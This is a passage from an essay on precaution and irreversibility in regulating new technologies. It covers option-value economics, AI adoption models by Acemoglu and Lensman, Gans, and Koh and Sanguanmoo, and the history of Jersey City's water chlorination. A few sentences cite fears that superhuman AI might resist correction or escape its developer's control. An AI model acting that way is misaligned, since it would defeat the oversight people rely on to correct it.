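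Abiri also thinks that strict oversight would have few drawbacks even if artificial general intelligence never arrived. This is the agency's asymmetry argument again, and he supports it with research showing that regulation does not have to hold back innovation. He notes that much of that research concerns environmental rules. A factory that has to fit a filter can still make its product, but a developer legally barred from training a stronger model cannot make that model. His evidence therefore supports compulsory testing better than it supports a halt.

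### Whether AI is different in kind

Many investors do not accept that AI is a special case. The venture capital firm a16z describes AI as owned and controlled by people, "like any other technology". One of its partners, Pande (2023), wrote in *Fortune* that the more pessimistic fears are new versions of old problems. Swindlers, for example, went from selling snake oil at the door to writing letters and then sending emails. Pande expects that in 30 years people will feel about AI as they now do about electricity and cars. The firm and Pande both have money at stake, but their objection deserves an answer. People who expected the internet to end work also believed it was unprecedented. If people say this about one new technology after another, their calling AI "different in kind" is weak evidence that it is.

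To answer the objection, someone who thinks AI is different has to say which difference matters. For Yudkowsky, Soares and Abiri, it is that the technology itself might work against the people trying to correct it. Greater power or usefulness would not be enough, since electricity had both. Asbestos stayed in use because it was cheap and companies defended it, but the fibres themselves could not resist removal. When a16z describes AI as controlled by people, it assumes what is in dispute. Pande's example of fraud does not settle the dispute either, because it involves people misusing AI. He may well be right that societies will cope with fraud as they have before.

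Even so, the asbestos case gives only limited support to warnings about superhuman AI. Deane was reporting injuries that doctors had already seen, while Bourgon was forecasting, from theory and tests on weaker models, the behaviour of systems not yet built. CFCs are a closer precedent, since the United States banned them in aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. But the American government knew exactly which chemicals it was banning. A government that wanted to act on Bourgon's warning would first have to answer Guilmain's objection that nobody has defined superintelligence. Bourgon would avoid this problem by controlling the specialised chips and very large data centres that developers need to build superintelligence, which officials can at least find and count.

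## The view that caution should depend on whether a choice can be undone

Wildavsky believed in trial and error but still wanted governments to guard against mistakes a society could not recover from. The European Environment Agency favours early action and is most willing to accept false alarms when the harm could be permanent. Both sides therefore care whether people could later undo a mistake. A third group of writers makes this the main question. They would let people experiment with a technology if changing course later would be easy, but would go slowly if it would be hard or impossible.

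Collingridge concluded from his own dilemma that people usually forecast the effects of a young technology badly, and that they would do better to keep the ability to change it after it has spread. He favoured decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct. For example, a country that expects to need more electricity can spend ten years building one large power station, or it can add a small one every year. If demand grows more slowly than expected, the country can stop adding small stations, whereas it would have wasted much of its money on a half-built large one.

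Flexibility usually costs money, though. Small power stations may produce more expensive electricity than a large one, and a hospital that keeps paper records in case its software fails must pay to store them. Collingridge's advice does not settle how much a society should pay to keep its options open. Economists had begun working on that question a few years before he wrote.

### The value of keeping a choice open

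The standard example comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The authorities have to decide whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to loggers. If they preserve it this year, they can still log it next year, but if they log it, they cannot get it back within any period that matters to them. If they expect to learn later how much people will value the forest, preserving it has an extra advantage, because they can act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should mark down the expected benefits of an irreversible project to account for the options it removes, which generally means restricting the activity to some extent.

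Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average value make irreversible choices too often. This is true even of risk-neutral planners, who mind a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as much as a certain loss of 10. So the case for waiting depends on expecting to know more later rather than on an aversion to risk.

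Economists call this extra advantage of waiting "quasi-option value". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the costs or benefits are uncertain and people can learn more about them while they wait.

Sunstein turned the idea into a legal principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, he thinks they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In his 2008 essay, he compares them to an investor who buys land containing gold that would cost too much to mine today. The investor can mine the gold if doing so becomes cheaper, and otherwise loses only the price of the land. Regulators buy their option by taking precautions, which cost money or require giving up benefits.

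The judge Richard Posner applied this reasoning to climate change. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and stays there, so modest cuts in emissions now would make it cheaper to slow or stop the warming later if it proves dangerous. Sunstein calls this attitude "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". The labels can be confusing when applied to a new technology, because a government can keep its options open by waiting if nobody uses the technology yet, whereas it had to act on carbon dioxide because factories and cars were already emitting it.

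Sunstein does not say how large the premium should be, because it depends on the details of each case. A modest version of the idea is already law in the United States. Federal agencies must discuss any irreversible commitment of resources before they build a road through a wilderness or license a nuclear plant, and the courts have required them to do so early enough to affect the decision.

### A worked example

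Suppose that a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it costs H in each period that people use it. The units might be billions of pounds, and a period might be five years. The government is neutral about risk and cares equally about both periods.

If researchers can discover the truth during the first period without anyone using the technology, the government can wait and launch it only if it is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10, or 9.

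If the government launches the technology at once, the first period is worth 9 − 0.1H on average. By the end of that period everyone knows whether the technology is harmful. If the government can withdraw it, the second period is worth 9, as before, for a total of 18 − 0.1H. If the government cannot withdraw it, any harm continues, and the total is 18 − 0.2H.

Launching the technology is better than waiting if H is below 90 when the government can undo the launch, but only if H is below 45 when it cannot. When H is between 45 and 90, the government should launch only if it can undo the launch, even though the odds and the possible harm are the same either way. Below 45 or above 90, reversibility does not change the decision. The table gives the value of each choice for any H and for an H of 60.

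| Choice | Value | Value if H = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now, able to withdraw | 18 − 0.1H | 12 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 9 | 9 |
| Try at one-tenth scale, unable to withdraw | 9.9 − 0.02H | 8.7 |
| Launch now, unable to withdraw | 18 − 0.2H | 6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 9 − 0.1H | 3 |

Henry's planners, who look only at averages, would get this wrong. When H is 60, the technology is worth 3 per period on average, so they would expect 6 from an irreversible launch now and 3 from a launch one period later, and they would launch at once. But a government that waits and learns gets 9. Learning therefore raises the value of waiting from 3 to 9, and this gain of 6 is the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that investment theorists use "option value" for a different measure, which compares waiting and learning with the best immediate choice.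 Here that measure is 9 minus 6, or 3.

If waiting teaches nothing, an irreversible launch, worth 6, is better than a delay, worth 3. People who call for a pause therefore need to explain what anyone would learn during it, or what else would improve. Suppose engineers learned nothing about whether the original design was harmful, but used the time to add safeguards that halved the chance of harm. A launch in the second period would then be worth 6.5, slightly more than launching immediately.

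A small trial can be a good compromise. At one-tenth scale, the first period is worth 0.3 on average. If the technology proves safe, the government launches it fully, which is worth 9. If it proves harmful, the tenth already in use keeps doing damage, at an average cost of 0.6. The total is 8.7, almost as good as waiting and learning. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, the trial is the best choice for a technology it cannot withdraw. If the government can end the trial, the trial is worth 9.3, which is better than waiting even if waiting would reveal whether the technology is safe. This assumes that the harm grows in proportion to the scale, and that a trial of this size is large enough to reveal it.

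Real decisions are rarely all or nothing, and most people dislike risk. Under those conditions, the prospect of better science may not favour caution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied how much of a possibly toxic substance people should consume while scientists are still investigating it. Better science gives people a reason to keep their options open, but it will also let them respond more precisely later, which makes cutting back today less urgent. Gollier and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people set something aside for it. The researchers consider this condition plausible but quite restrictive.

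### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the example, the best choice depends heavily on how people find out about a harm. Economists who have modelled AI make different assumptions about this and give different advice.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people will learn more about a new technology's risks over time, however few use it. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models were harming students' learning.

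Each year that passes without a disaster makes one less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen and an average wait of 20 years if it will. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once its yearly gain is greater than the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back and by the total loss that would follow. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and the others should follow, slowly to begin with and then faster.

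In this illustration the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, half the sectors that adopt the new one cannot switch back after a disaster, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so rapid improvement makes being unable to give it up more harmful. Rapid improvement also places more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay at the start matters less. But the result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed the value of what the technology produces. In sectors where the possible damage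 is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Another major reason for the long delays is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so society loses almost nothing by waiting at first. With the slower rate of improvement, their formula gives no adoption for about the first 18 years. But hundreds of millions of people already use AI, and many of them presumably find it better than what they used before, so they would lose something from the first day of a delay.

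Private firms would adopt the technology faster than is best for society, because other people bear part of the harm. Firms might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Filling social media with AI disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector, if it knew how much damage each might do. A single tax on every sector would slow adoption without changing which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that governments could let the safer sectors adopt the technology and bar the most dangerous ones from using it until the risk has fallen. They call this policy a regulatory sandbox.

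*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption. In its main model, regulators learn nothing by waiting, because they can discover a harm only if people are using the technology, and they are more likely to notice it when more people do.

If the government can withdraw the technology, it has a strong reason to use it early. Suppose that in the worked example the chance of harm were 20 per cent instead of 10, with H still at 60. The first period would lose 4 on average. But there would be an 80 per cent chance that the technology was safe and the government could use it with confidence in the second period, which would add 8 on average. The launch as a whole would be worth 4. Even a pessimistic government should therefore go ahead, because the expected loss in the first period is smaller than the expected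 gain from learning whether the technology is safe.

If the government cannot withdraw the technology, Gans's advice depends on the government's initial beliefs about AI. An optimistic government should adopt AI more slowly than it would if it expected to learn nothing more, because it may soon discover a mistake that it cannot correct. A pessimistic government that would otherwise not adopt AI at all may have reason to allow some use in order to learn.

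In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, called on AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In a Project Syndicate commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans proposed small-scale experiments instead, which would reveal harms while it was still possible to limit the damage.

This proposal does not fit easily with his own model, in which a small experiment usually reveals little. If a trial at one-tenth scale had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the harm, its value in the worked example would fall from 8.7 to about 3.8, below the 6 for an irreversible launch at full scale. The best first step would be a much larger launch, at three-quarters scale, worth about 6.4. Small trials are worthwhile only if they reveal a lot for their size. Medical trials often do, because doctors who follow a few thousand patients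 closely may notice a side effect that millions of unmonitored users would take years to connect with the drug.

Gans is also wary of relying on laboratory tests. Testers can measure a system's direct effects, but it is much harder to predict how people will adjust to it. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. AI that writes essays makes students harder to assess and may discourage them, so it might do badly in a test, yet over several years it could give them personal tuition they would never otherwise have had.

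Governments can also make a technology easier to reverse before they know whether they will need to. Gans suggests paying for research into several different designs of AI, so that a regulator who finds a fault in the dominant design has something to switch to. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military needs shaped the choice of reactor and the industry then kept to it. He also suggests creating a library of time-stamped historical records that nobody could alter, so people could later tell genuine documents from AI forgeries. In the worked example, funding other designs would raise the value of a launch from 6 towards 12.

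### Speed limits

People usually learn about a technology's side effects both by using it more widely and by waiting. Some side effects appear only when many people use the technology, some only after years, and some only after years of wide use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, either by developing it further or by deploying it more widely. A regulator can tax or restrict the firm.

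Their results depend on several assumptions. The technology is either good, so society gains more as it grows, or bad, so society loses more. The firm can never scale the technology back, and it knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does. The firm is also more eager than society to continue, either because others bear some of the harm or because the firm takes an outsized share of the gains.

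Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it made the decision using only what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm pays no tax while it stays within the limit. The regulator reviews the limit each period and raises it if the news is good.

In the worked example, H is 60 and the technology cannot be withdrawn. A regulator who could learn the truth by waiting would set the first limit at zero, then raise it to full scale one period later if the technology had proved safe. If regulators could learn only from use, as Gans assumes, the first limit would be three-quarters of full scale.

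In their first theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when a regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, no policy gives society a better worst-case outcome than the adaptive speed limit. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not and always goes up to the limit, so society does as well as it would with the regulator in charge. A firm that knows more may stop short of the limit. Because the firm is keener to press on than society is, any danger that deters it would also deter society, so its extra caution never leaves society worse off on average.

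The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A regulator may threaten a heavy tax but later prefer not to impose it, and a firm that foresees this can ignore the threat. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator could not switch to another policy that does at least as well in every case and better in some. They proved that when the technology has finitely many possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best guarantee in the first theorem.

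These are strong reasons to prefer a limit to a tax, but they do not show where the limit should be. To calculate it, a regulator has to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do this soundly for the largest risks from AI. The regulator also has to measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit, problems that Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open. Their model has a single firm, so it leaves out foreign rivals whom the regulator cannot restrain. A limit also does not help when a firm is less eager than society, as a drug company may be if it holds back a useful medicine for fear of lawsuits.

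Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. But a good outcome is weak evidence that taking a risk was wise. In the worked example, the technology is safe nine times out of ten, so most irreversible launches turn out well even when waiting would have been better.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

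A government that holds a technology back also causes losses it cannot undo. Sunstein accepts this objection to his own principle. A company that installs equipment to cut its emissions cannot get its money back if the danger turns out to be slight. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants, which could also do permanent harm. Sunstein quotes Fisher's admission that, for climate change, it is not clear in the abstract whether uncertainty is a reason to invest sooner or later. Regulators have to compare the size and likelihood of the irreversible losses on each side. When Sunstein did this for climate change in 2008, he concluded that the losses from warming justified the cost of larger cuts in emissions.

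Some defenders of precaution think critics make too much of this objection. *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, from the American advocacy group the Center for Progressive Reform, argues that the two sides are often far from equal. For example, a country could avoid drilling many offshore oil wells by saving energy, which the group believes carries no appreciable risk. This is a good answer where a harmless alternative exists, but a patient waiting for a new medicine may have nothing else to try.

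The worked example already includes the ordinary loss from delay, because a government that waits gets no benefit from the technology in the first period. But some benefits disappear if people wait. A vaccine may be of little use once an epidemic has passed. If the technology in the example were worthless unless the government launched it at once, waiting would be worth nothing, and even an irreversible launch, worth 6, would be better.

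Waiting also keeps an option open only if the government is willing to use it. A government that restricts a safe technology and never lifts the restriction gets 0 from waiting, whatever its scientists discover. The calculation therefore favours delay most when the government decides in advance what it wants to find out and what result would lead it to lift the restriction.

### When almost everything is irreversible

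In a strict sense every choice is irreversible, because nobody can get the time back, and a principle about irreversible harm would be useless if it applied to every choice. Sunstein replies that the harm must also be serious. But then irreversibility may matter only as an "amplifier" that makes a serious harm worse, and his principle becomes part of the ordinary advice to take more care over greater dangers.

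Option value makes the role of irreversibility more definite, because the government can ask what reversing a launch would cost. Suppose that in the worked example, with H at 60, the government can withdraw a harmful technology after one period by paying a cost of C. There is a one-in-ten chance that it will have to, so a launch is worth 12 − 0.1C. If withdrawal costs 30, launching and waiting are equally good, and if it costs more, the government should wait. The government has to estimate the cost, but it doesn't have to decide whether the technology is truly reversible. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that some effects fade once people stop causing them, while others last until somebody works to reverse them, and the government has to pay for repairs only when the effects last.

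This method works less well for losses that people cannot express as a single number like H, such as the extinction of a species. Sunstein therefore believes that option value suits climate change better than extinction. For extinction, he offers no formula and advises only that people recognise the loss as different in kind.

### Harms that a small trial would miss

A small trial is a good guide only if the harm at small scale resembles the harm at large scale. Some harms appear only past a threshold. A lake can absorb some fertiliser with little visible change, then fill with algae when farmers add a little more. A trial on a single farm would not have revealed the problem.

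Suppose the technology in the worked example does harm only when more than half the population uses it. A trial at one-tenth scale would go well whether or not the technology was dangerous, so the chance of harm would still be 10 per cent afterwards. If H were 100, a full launch in the second period would be worth −1, so the government ought to abandon the technology. But it would go ahead with the launch if it took the successful trial as proof of safety.

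Other harms are as bad at small scale as at large. An engineered organism that can reproduce in the wild may spread as far from one field as from a thousand. A trial at one-tenth scale would then bring a tenth of the benefit and all of the harm. With H at 60 and no way to withdraw the organism, the trial would be worth −2.1, so it would be better never to use the technology. Even a full launch would be better than the trial, since it would do the same harm and bring more benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar fear about superhuman AI, because a single system that escaped its developer's control might cause a catastrophe.

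A trial can also be too short. A five-year trial of asbestos in one factory would have found almost nothing, however carefully the doctors examined the workers.

Regulators can reduce these problems by allowing a technology to grow in steps and looking for early signs of trouble at each one. In the lake example, they could measure the nutrients in the water long before the algae appeared. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit allows for this, since the regulator can hold the technology at one level for as long as it likes before permitting the next. But the regulator has to know which signs to look for, and they have to appear before the threshold. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model nobody can scale the technology back, so a regulator who discovers the threshold by crossing it can only stop further growth.

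## Water chlorination, its early opponents and its later risks

In May 1910 lawyers for Jersey City objected that nobody could know what chlorinated water would do to people who drank it for years. By then the local water company had been adding a chlorine compound to the supply for about twenty months. Its tests showed that the compound killed germs, but more of the same tests would not have answered the objection. The chemicals that worry regulators today were almost certainly in the water already, but chemists did not find them there until the 1970s.

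### A contract for pure water

The dispute began over the price of Jersey City's new waterworks. The city had taken its water from the Passaic river until the 1890s, when the river became too dirty to drink from. In 1899 it hired a contractor, Patrick Flynn, to build the new works. According to Judge Stevens in *Mayor of Jersey City v. Flynn*, the contract required Flynn to supply "pure and wholesome water" and allowed the city to buy the finished works for $7,595,000. Flynn passed the contract to the Jersey City Water Supply Company, which built a reservoir on the Rockaway river at Boonton, 23 miles west of the city, and turned on the water in May 1904. The next year the city sued to buy the works at a lower price, because it thought the company had not built what it had promised.

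In his opinion of 1 May 1908, Stevens found that the water was usually good, because sunlight and slow settling in the large reservoir removed most of the contamination. Two or three times a year, however, it reached the city with too many bacteria, including some from sewage. In June the court allowed the city to deduct from the price the cost of building sewers and sewage works for the towns upstream. It also gave the company ninety days to propose another way of keeping the water pure.

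John Leal, a doctor who advised the company, thought sewers would do little good because he believed rain washed most of the bacteria into the river from soil, roads and manured fields. He had been experimenting with chlorine compounds since the late 1890s. He chose chloride of lime, a cheap bleaching powder that kills bacteria by forming hypochlorous acid in water. George Fuller, an engineer, designed the equipment. His colleague George Johnson ran it, having just used the same powder on the animals' drinking water at the Chicago stockyards. On 26 September 1908 they began treating 40 million gallons a day, the supply of about 200,000 people.

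Leal admitted under cross-examination that he had not notified the city. However, papers filed with the New Jersey Court of Errors and Appeals (1918) show that the company had given its plan to the court three weeks before it switched on the plant. *How One Man Poisoned a City's Water Supply*, a popular account, therefore exaggerates in saying that he acted in "almost complete secrecy". The part of the plan that the city later quoted described sterilising the water with "oxygen liberated in an active state", and did not mention bleach. Chemists then thought the powder worked this way, but the description would have meant little to the people of Jersey City, who had no chance to refuse the water.

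### What the opponents feared

Scientists as well as the public disliked the idea of putting chemicals in drinking water. In 1894 Thomas Drown, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called chemical disinfection "repellent". In the DrexelNow interview *How Two Men Helped Rid the U.S. of Typhoid*, the engineer and historian Michael McGuire traces the fear partly to dishonest manufacturers who put cheap chemicals in food and sold useless mixtures as medicine. That experience gave people some reason to distrust chemicals in their water.

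Residents of Lincoln, England, had already complained when Alexander Houston treated the city's water with a similar compound during a typhoid epidemic in 1904 and 1905. They disliked the taste and said that the water harmed plants, fish and birds and drew too much tannin out of their tea. According to *Chlorination of Water* (Race, 1918), nobody produced evidence for these injuries, and Houston hung a cage of goldfish in the treated water as a continuous test.

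Jersey City made more serious objections. The court had asked William Magie, one of its former chief judges, to examine Leal's method, and in May 1910 he reported in the company's favour. The city replied that chloride of lime was a poison that would leave a harmful residue if the company used enough of it. It called the treatment an experiment whose long-term effects were "unknown and now unknowable", and said its safety depended too much on the workers' skill and care. It also argued that sewers would keep filth out of the river, whereas the powder would only kill some of the germs in the filth. The city had money at stake, since it could deduct the cost of the sewers only if the powder failed, but the company had just as much reason to defend the powder.

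The company had a good answer to the charge of poisoning. G. A. Hulett, a chemist at Princeton, testified that he had looked for free chlorine in the treated water and found none. He calculated that there might in theory be 6.4 parts in a trillion. Others pointed out that an adult would then have to drink more than 2.5 million gallons to take in as much chlorine as doctors sometimes gave typhoid patients. These details come from a 1911 handbook that Johnson wrote for the United States Geological Survey (USGS). Johnson went further than the testimony, writing that the treatment had a "total absence of poisonous features", both in the chemical itself and in anything it broke down into. He had much less evidence about what the chlorine might turn into than the good evidence he had about the chlorine itself.

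The evidence that the powder killed bacteria was much stronger. In December 1908, the bacterial count in daily samples averaged 559 before treatment and 2.7 after. These figures helped persuade the chemist William Pitt Mason, who had opposed chemical disinfection. In *The Purification of Water Supplies by the Use of Hypochlorites*, Mason (1909) told fellow opponents that they "must change our position". Jersey City's water commissioners were not persuaded. According to *A Public Health Giant Step*, they followed Leal, Fuller and Johnson to a waterworks convention in Milwaukee in June 1909, hoping to stop the delegates from endorsing the treatment.

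### The ruling, and a witness who changed his mind

Magie heard about 3,000 pages of testimony. He found that the treatment destroyed dangerous germs, left no harmful substance in the water and made it purer than other cities' water. The court confirmed his report in November 1910. All ten appeal judges who took part upheld the decision in *Mayor of Jersey City v. Jersey City Water Supply Co* (1911), and that October the city paid for the waterworks and took them over.

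The decree allowed either side to return to court for further orders needed to carry it out, and in 1918 the city did so. Johnson, who had testified for the company in 1909, now testified for the city. He swore that he would not have spoken so confidently in 1909 if he had known what he had since learned. Cold water weakened the chlorine, and germs inside particles of dirt survived it. The right dose also varied with the condition of the water, so an operator could easily add too little to kill the germs, or so much that people could taste it. Johnson had begun publishing these weaknesses in September 1910, before the court confirmed Magie's report.

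The city listed thirteen pieces of new evidence, but harm from drinking chlorinated water was not among them. It had objected to chlorine as a poison in 1910, but after ten years of use it complained mainly that the treatment was too weak for such dirty water and sometimes made it taste unpleasant. The original fear does not count as a regulatory false positive by Hansen and Tickner's definition, because no authority acted on it.

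The court dismissed the petition in October 1918, and the city appealed. The company's lawyers argued that the earlier judges had only needed to decide whether the water was pure "so far as human intelligence could determine that question at that time". They added that the company had already distributed its assets to its bondholders and shareholders. If the city had discovered a real poison, it could have stopped adding the powder in an afternoon, but it would still have struggled to make the company pay for a replacement.

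By then chlorination was common. Jersey City's treatment cost about 14 cents per million gallons, or $5.60 a day. Filtering the same supply quickly through sand, the best rival method, would have cost about $240 a day at Johnson's average price, including interest on the cost of the filters. Leal had not patented his method, so any city could copy it. By 1914 more than 21 million Americans were drinking chlorinated water, just over half of the people served by municipal waterworks. By 1918, according to Race, more than 1,000 North American cities and towns were using chlorine.

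### How many lives chlorine saved

Popular accounts often credit chlorine with a fall in typhoid that had begun much earlier. In Jersey City, typhoid killed 80 people per 100,000 in 1895, when the city drank from the Passaic. By 1898, after the city switched to a cleaner river, the rate was 40.6. In 1906, two years after the Boonton reservoir opened, it was 21.4. The death rate had therefore fallen by almost three-quarters before Leal chlorinated any of the water. These figures come from *A Public Health Giant Step*, which nevertheless attributes a "dramatic decline" in local typhoid to chlorination and gives no figure for any year after 1908.

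Filters had also reduced typhoid without chlorine. In Albany, New York, the disease killed 90 people per 100,000 a year in the decade before the city opened its filters in 1899, and 21 in the decade after. Across the United States, there were about 100 cases per 100,000 people in 1900 and 33.8 in 1920, according to *History of Drinking Water Treatment* by the CDC, the American public health agency. The CDC credits this fall jointly to water treatment, cleaner sources, and better sanitation and hygiene.

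The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from a 2005 study of 13 large American cities by the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller. They attributed 43 per cent of the fall in the overall death rate between 1900 and 1936 to clean water. *How One Man Poisoned a City's Water Supply* reports this as a 43 per cent reduction in deaths, which is a much larger effect. For example, the average death rate in a larger group of cities fell from 1,840 to 1,164 per 100,000 between 1900 and 1940. A 43 per cent share of that fall would be 291 deaths per 100,000, or only 16 per cent of the original rate.

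Those figures are from 25 cities that Anderson, Charles and Rees used to test the earlier result in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022). They examined filtration and chlorination separately, along with sewage treatment, new aqueducts and rules on clean milk. For each measure, they compared the change in death rates after a city adopted it with the change in cities that had not yet adopted it. They adjusted for lasting differences between cities, events that affected every city at once, and each city's existing trend.

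In a 2019 draft of the study, Anderson and colleagues found that filtration reduced typhoid deaths by 36 per cent, deaths from diarrhoea and related illness by 14 per cent, and infant deaths by 11 to 12 per cent. Infant deaths had not been falling unusually fast before cities opened their filters, and they fell further in the years afterwards, which makes it more likely that the filters were the cause. But the effect on deaths at all ages was only 1 or 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance.

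The economists found no clear benefit from chlorination. In their main calculation, infant deaths rose by 9 or 10 per cent after cities adopted it, but this result disappeared when they made small changes to their method. They also found no good evidence that chlorine had reduced typhoid.

Anderson and colleagues also found that Cutler and Miller had copied 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths in their 2005 data incorrectly. For Pittsburgh in 1901, for example, they had apparently entered all 6,578 deaths in the city instead of the 1,580 infant deaths. Correcting the infant counts and removing some faulty entries for Memphis reduced the estimated effect of filtration on infant deaths from 35 per cent to about 12 per cent. Similar corrections, and a consistent way of estimating each city's population, reduced the estimated effect of filtration on all deaths from 15 per cent to about 8 per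 cent.

In a published comment on the reanalysis, Cutler and Miller (2022) accepted the clear errors and agreed that the effect on infants was smaller than they had thought, but they still attributed 38 per cent of the fall in total mortality to clean water. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to estimate a city's population between censuses, which took place only every ten years, and how to count a year in which a city opened its filters partway through. A wrong population estimate distorts the city's death rate. Better data might settle the population question, but Cutler and Miller say that ideal figures are hard to find.

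Whichever side is right, the 38 per cent is an estimate for filtration, and Cutler and Miller's comment does not attribute it to Leal's bleaching powder. McGuire's statement that the gains came "most importantly" from chlorine is hard to reconcile with either side's figures.

The evidence does not show that chlorine was useless. Many cities adopted it within a few years of one another, leaving few untreated cities for comparison, and others had already cleaned up their water by other means. Counts of deaths also leave out people who fell ill and recovered. *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a 2021 summary by Anderson, Charles and Rees for the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a later study that looked at Black and white infants separately. Chlorination had no visible effect on white infants, but it reduced deaths among Black infants by 9 per cent and deaths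 from diarrhoea among Black children under two by 17 per cent. The economists suggest that Black families may have been less able to afford to boil or disinfect their own water, or that their children were more often malnourished and so more vulnerable to infection.

### The by-products

Leaves and other plant matter in rivers and reservoirs decay into large brownish molecules called humic substances. When hypochlorous acid reacts with these molecules, it attaches chlorine atoms to them and breaks off small fragments. One of these fragments is chloroform, a carbon atom joined to one hydrogen atom and three chlorine atoms. If the water contains bromide, as it often does near the sea, bromine atoms replace some of the chlorine. Chloroform and the three similar chemicals that contain bromine are called trihalomethanes. Their concentration rises with the amount of chlorine and plant matter in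 the water, the water's temperature, and the time it spends in the pipes.

The pioneers of chlorination knew that chlorine reacted with organic matter, and at Lincoln they blamed this reaction for the water's unpleasant taste. But they could not separate and measure a few hundred-thousandths of a gram of chloroform in a litre of water. In 1974 Johannes Rook, a chemist at the Rotterdam waterworks, used gas chromatography to show that chlorination produced trihalomethanes, including chloroform. American government chemists reported the same thing that year. In 1976 the US National Cancer Institute found that large doses of chloroform caused kidney tumours in rats and liver tumours in mice.

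The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first limit on trihalomethanes in 1979, five years after the discovery and 71 years after Leal switched on his plant. Larger waterworks had to keep the average concentration below 100 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per litre. In 1998 the EPA lowered this to 80, extended it to smaller systems, and added a limit of 60 for haloacetic acids, another group of by-products. Since 2006 its rules have required waterworks to meet the limits at each testing site. Before that, a supplier could average the results across its whole network, so people at the far end of the pipes might regularly drink water above the limit.

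The EPA had also set a goal of no chloroform at all, on the assumption that any dose carries some risk. Wildavsky had criticised regulators for this assumption. An industry group challenged the goal, and in 2000 a federal appeals court struck it down because the agency's own evidence suggested that chloroform was harmless below a certain dose. The limit on trihalomethanes as a group stayed in force, since chloroform is only one of them and some of the others may be more dangerous.

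Studies of people give some support to the concern about cancer. In a 2025 review in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, Emilie Helte and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies. People with the highest exposure to trihalomethanes had a 33 per cent greater risk of bladder cancer (uncertainty range 4 to 71 per cent) and a 15 per cent greater risk of colorectal cancer (7 to 24 per cent) than those with the lowest. There were signs of extra risk even below the American and European limits, but Helte and colleagues judged the evidence suggestive and limited. For most other cancers, there was too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

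If the lifetime risk of bladder cancer were otherwise 20 in 1,000, and trihalomethanes raised it by a third, there would be about seven more cases among every 1,000 people with the highest exposure. That would be a serious harm across a large population, but a doctor would find it very hard to notice. Iro Evlampidou and colleagues estimated in 2020 that trihalomethanes might account for about 6,500 cases of bladder cancer a year in the European Union, or 5 per cent of the total.

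Both calculations assume that the by-products cause the cancer, which nobody has firmly established. Bladder cancer can take decades to develop, so researchers have to work out from old records what people drank. They also have to allow for smoking, which is a much larger cause of the disease. Trihalomethanes may not be the harmful by-products. Chemists have identified hundreds of others, and waterworks regularly test for only a few.

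### Cholera in Peru

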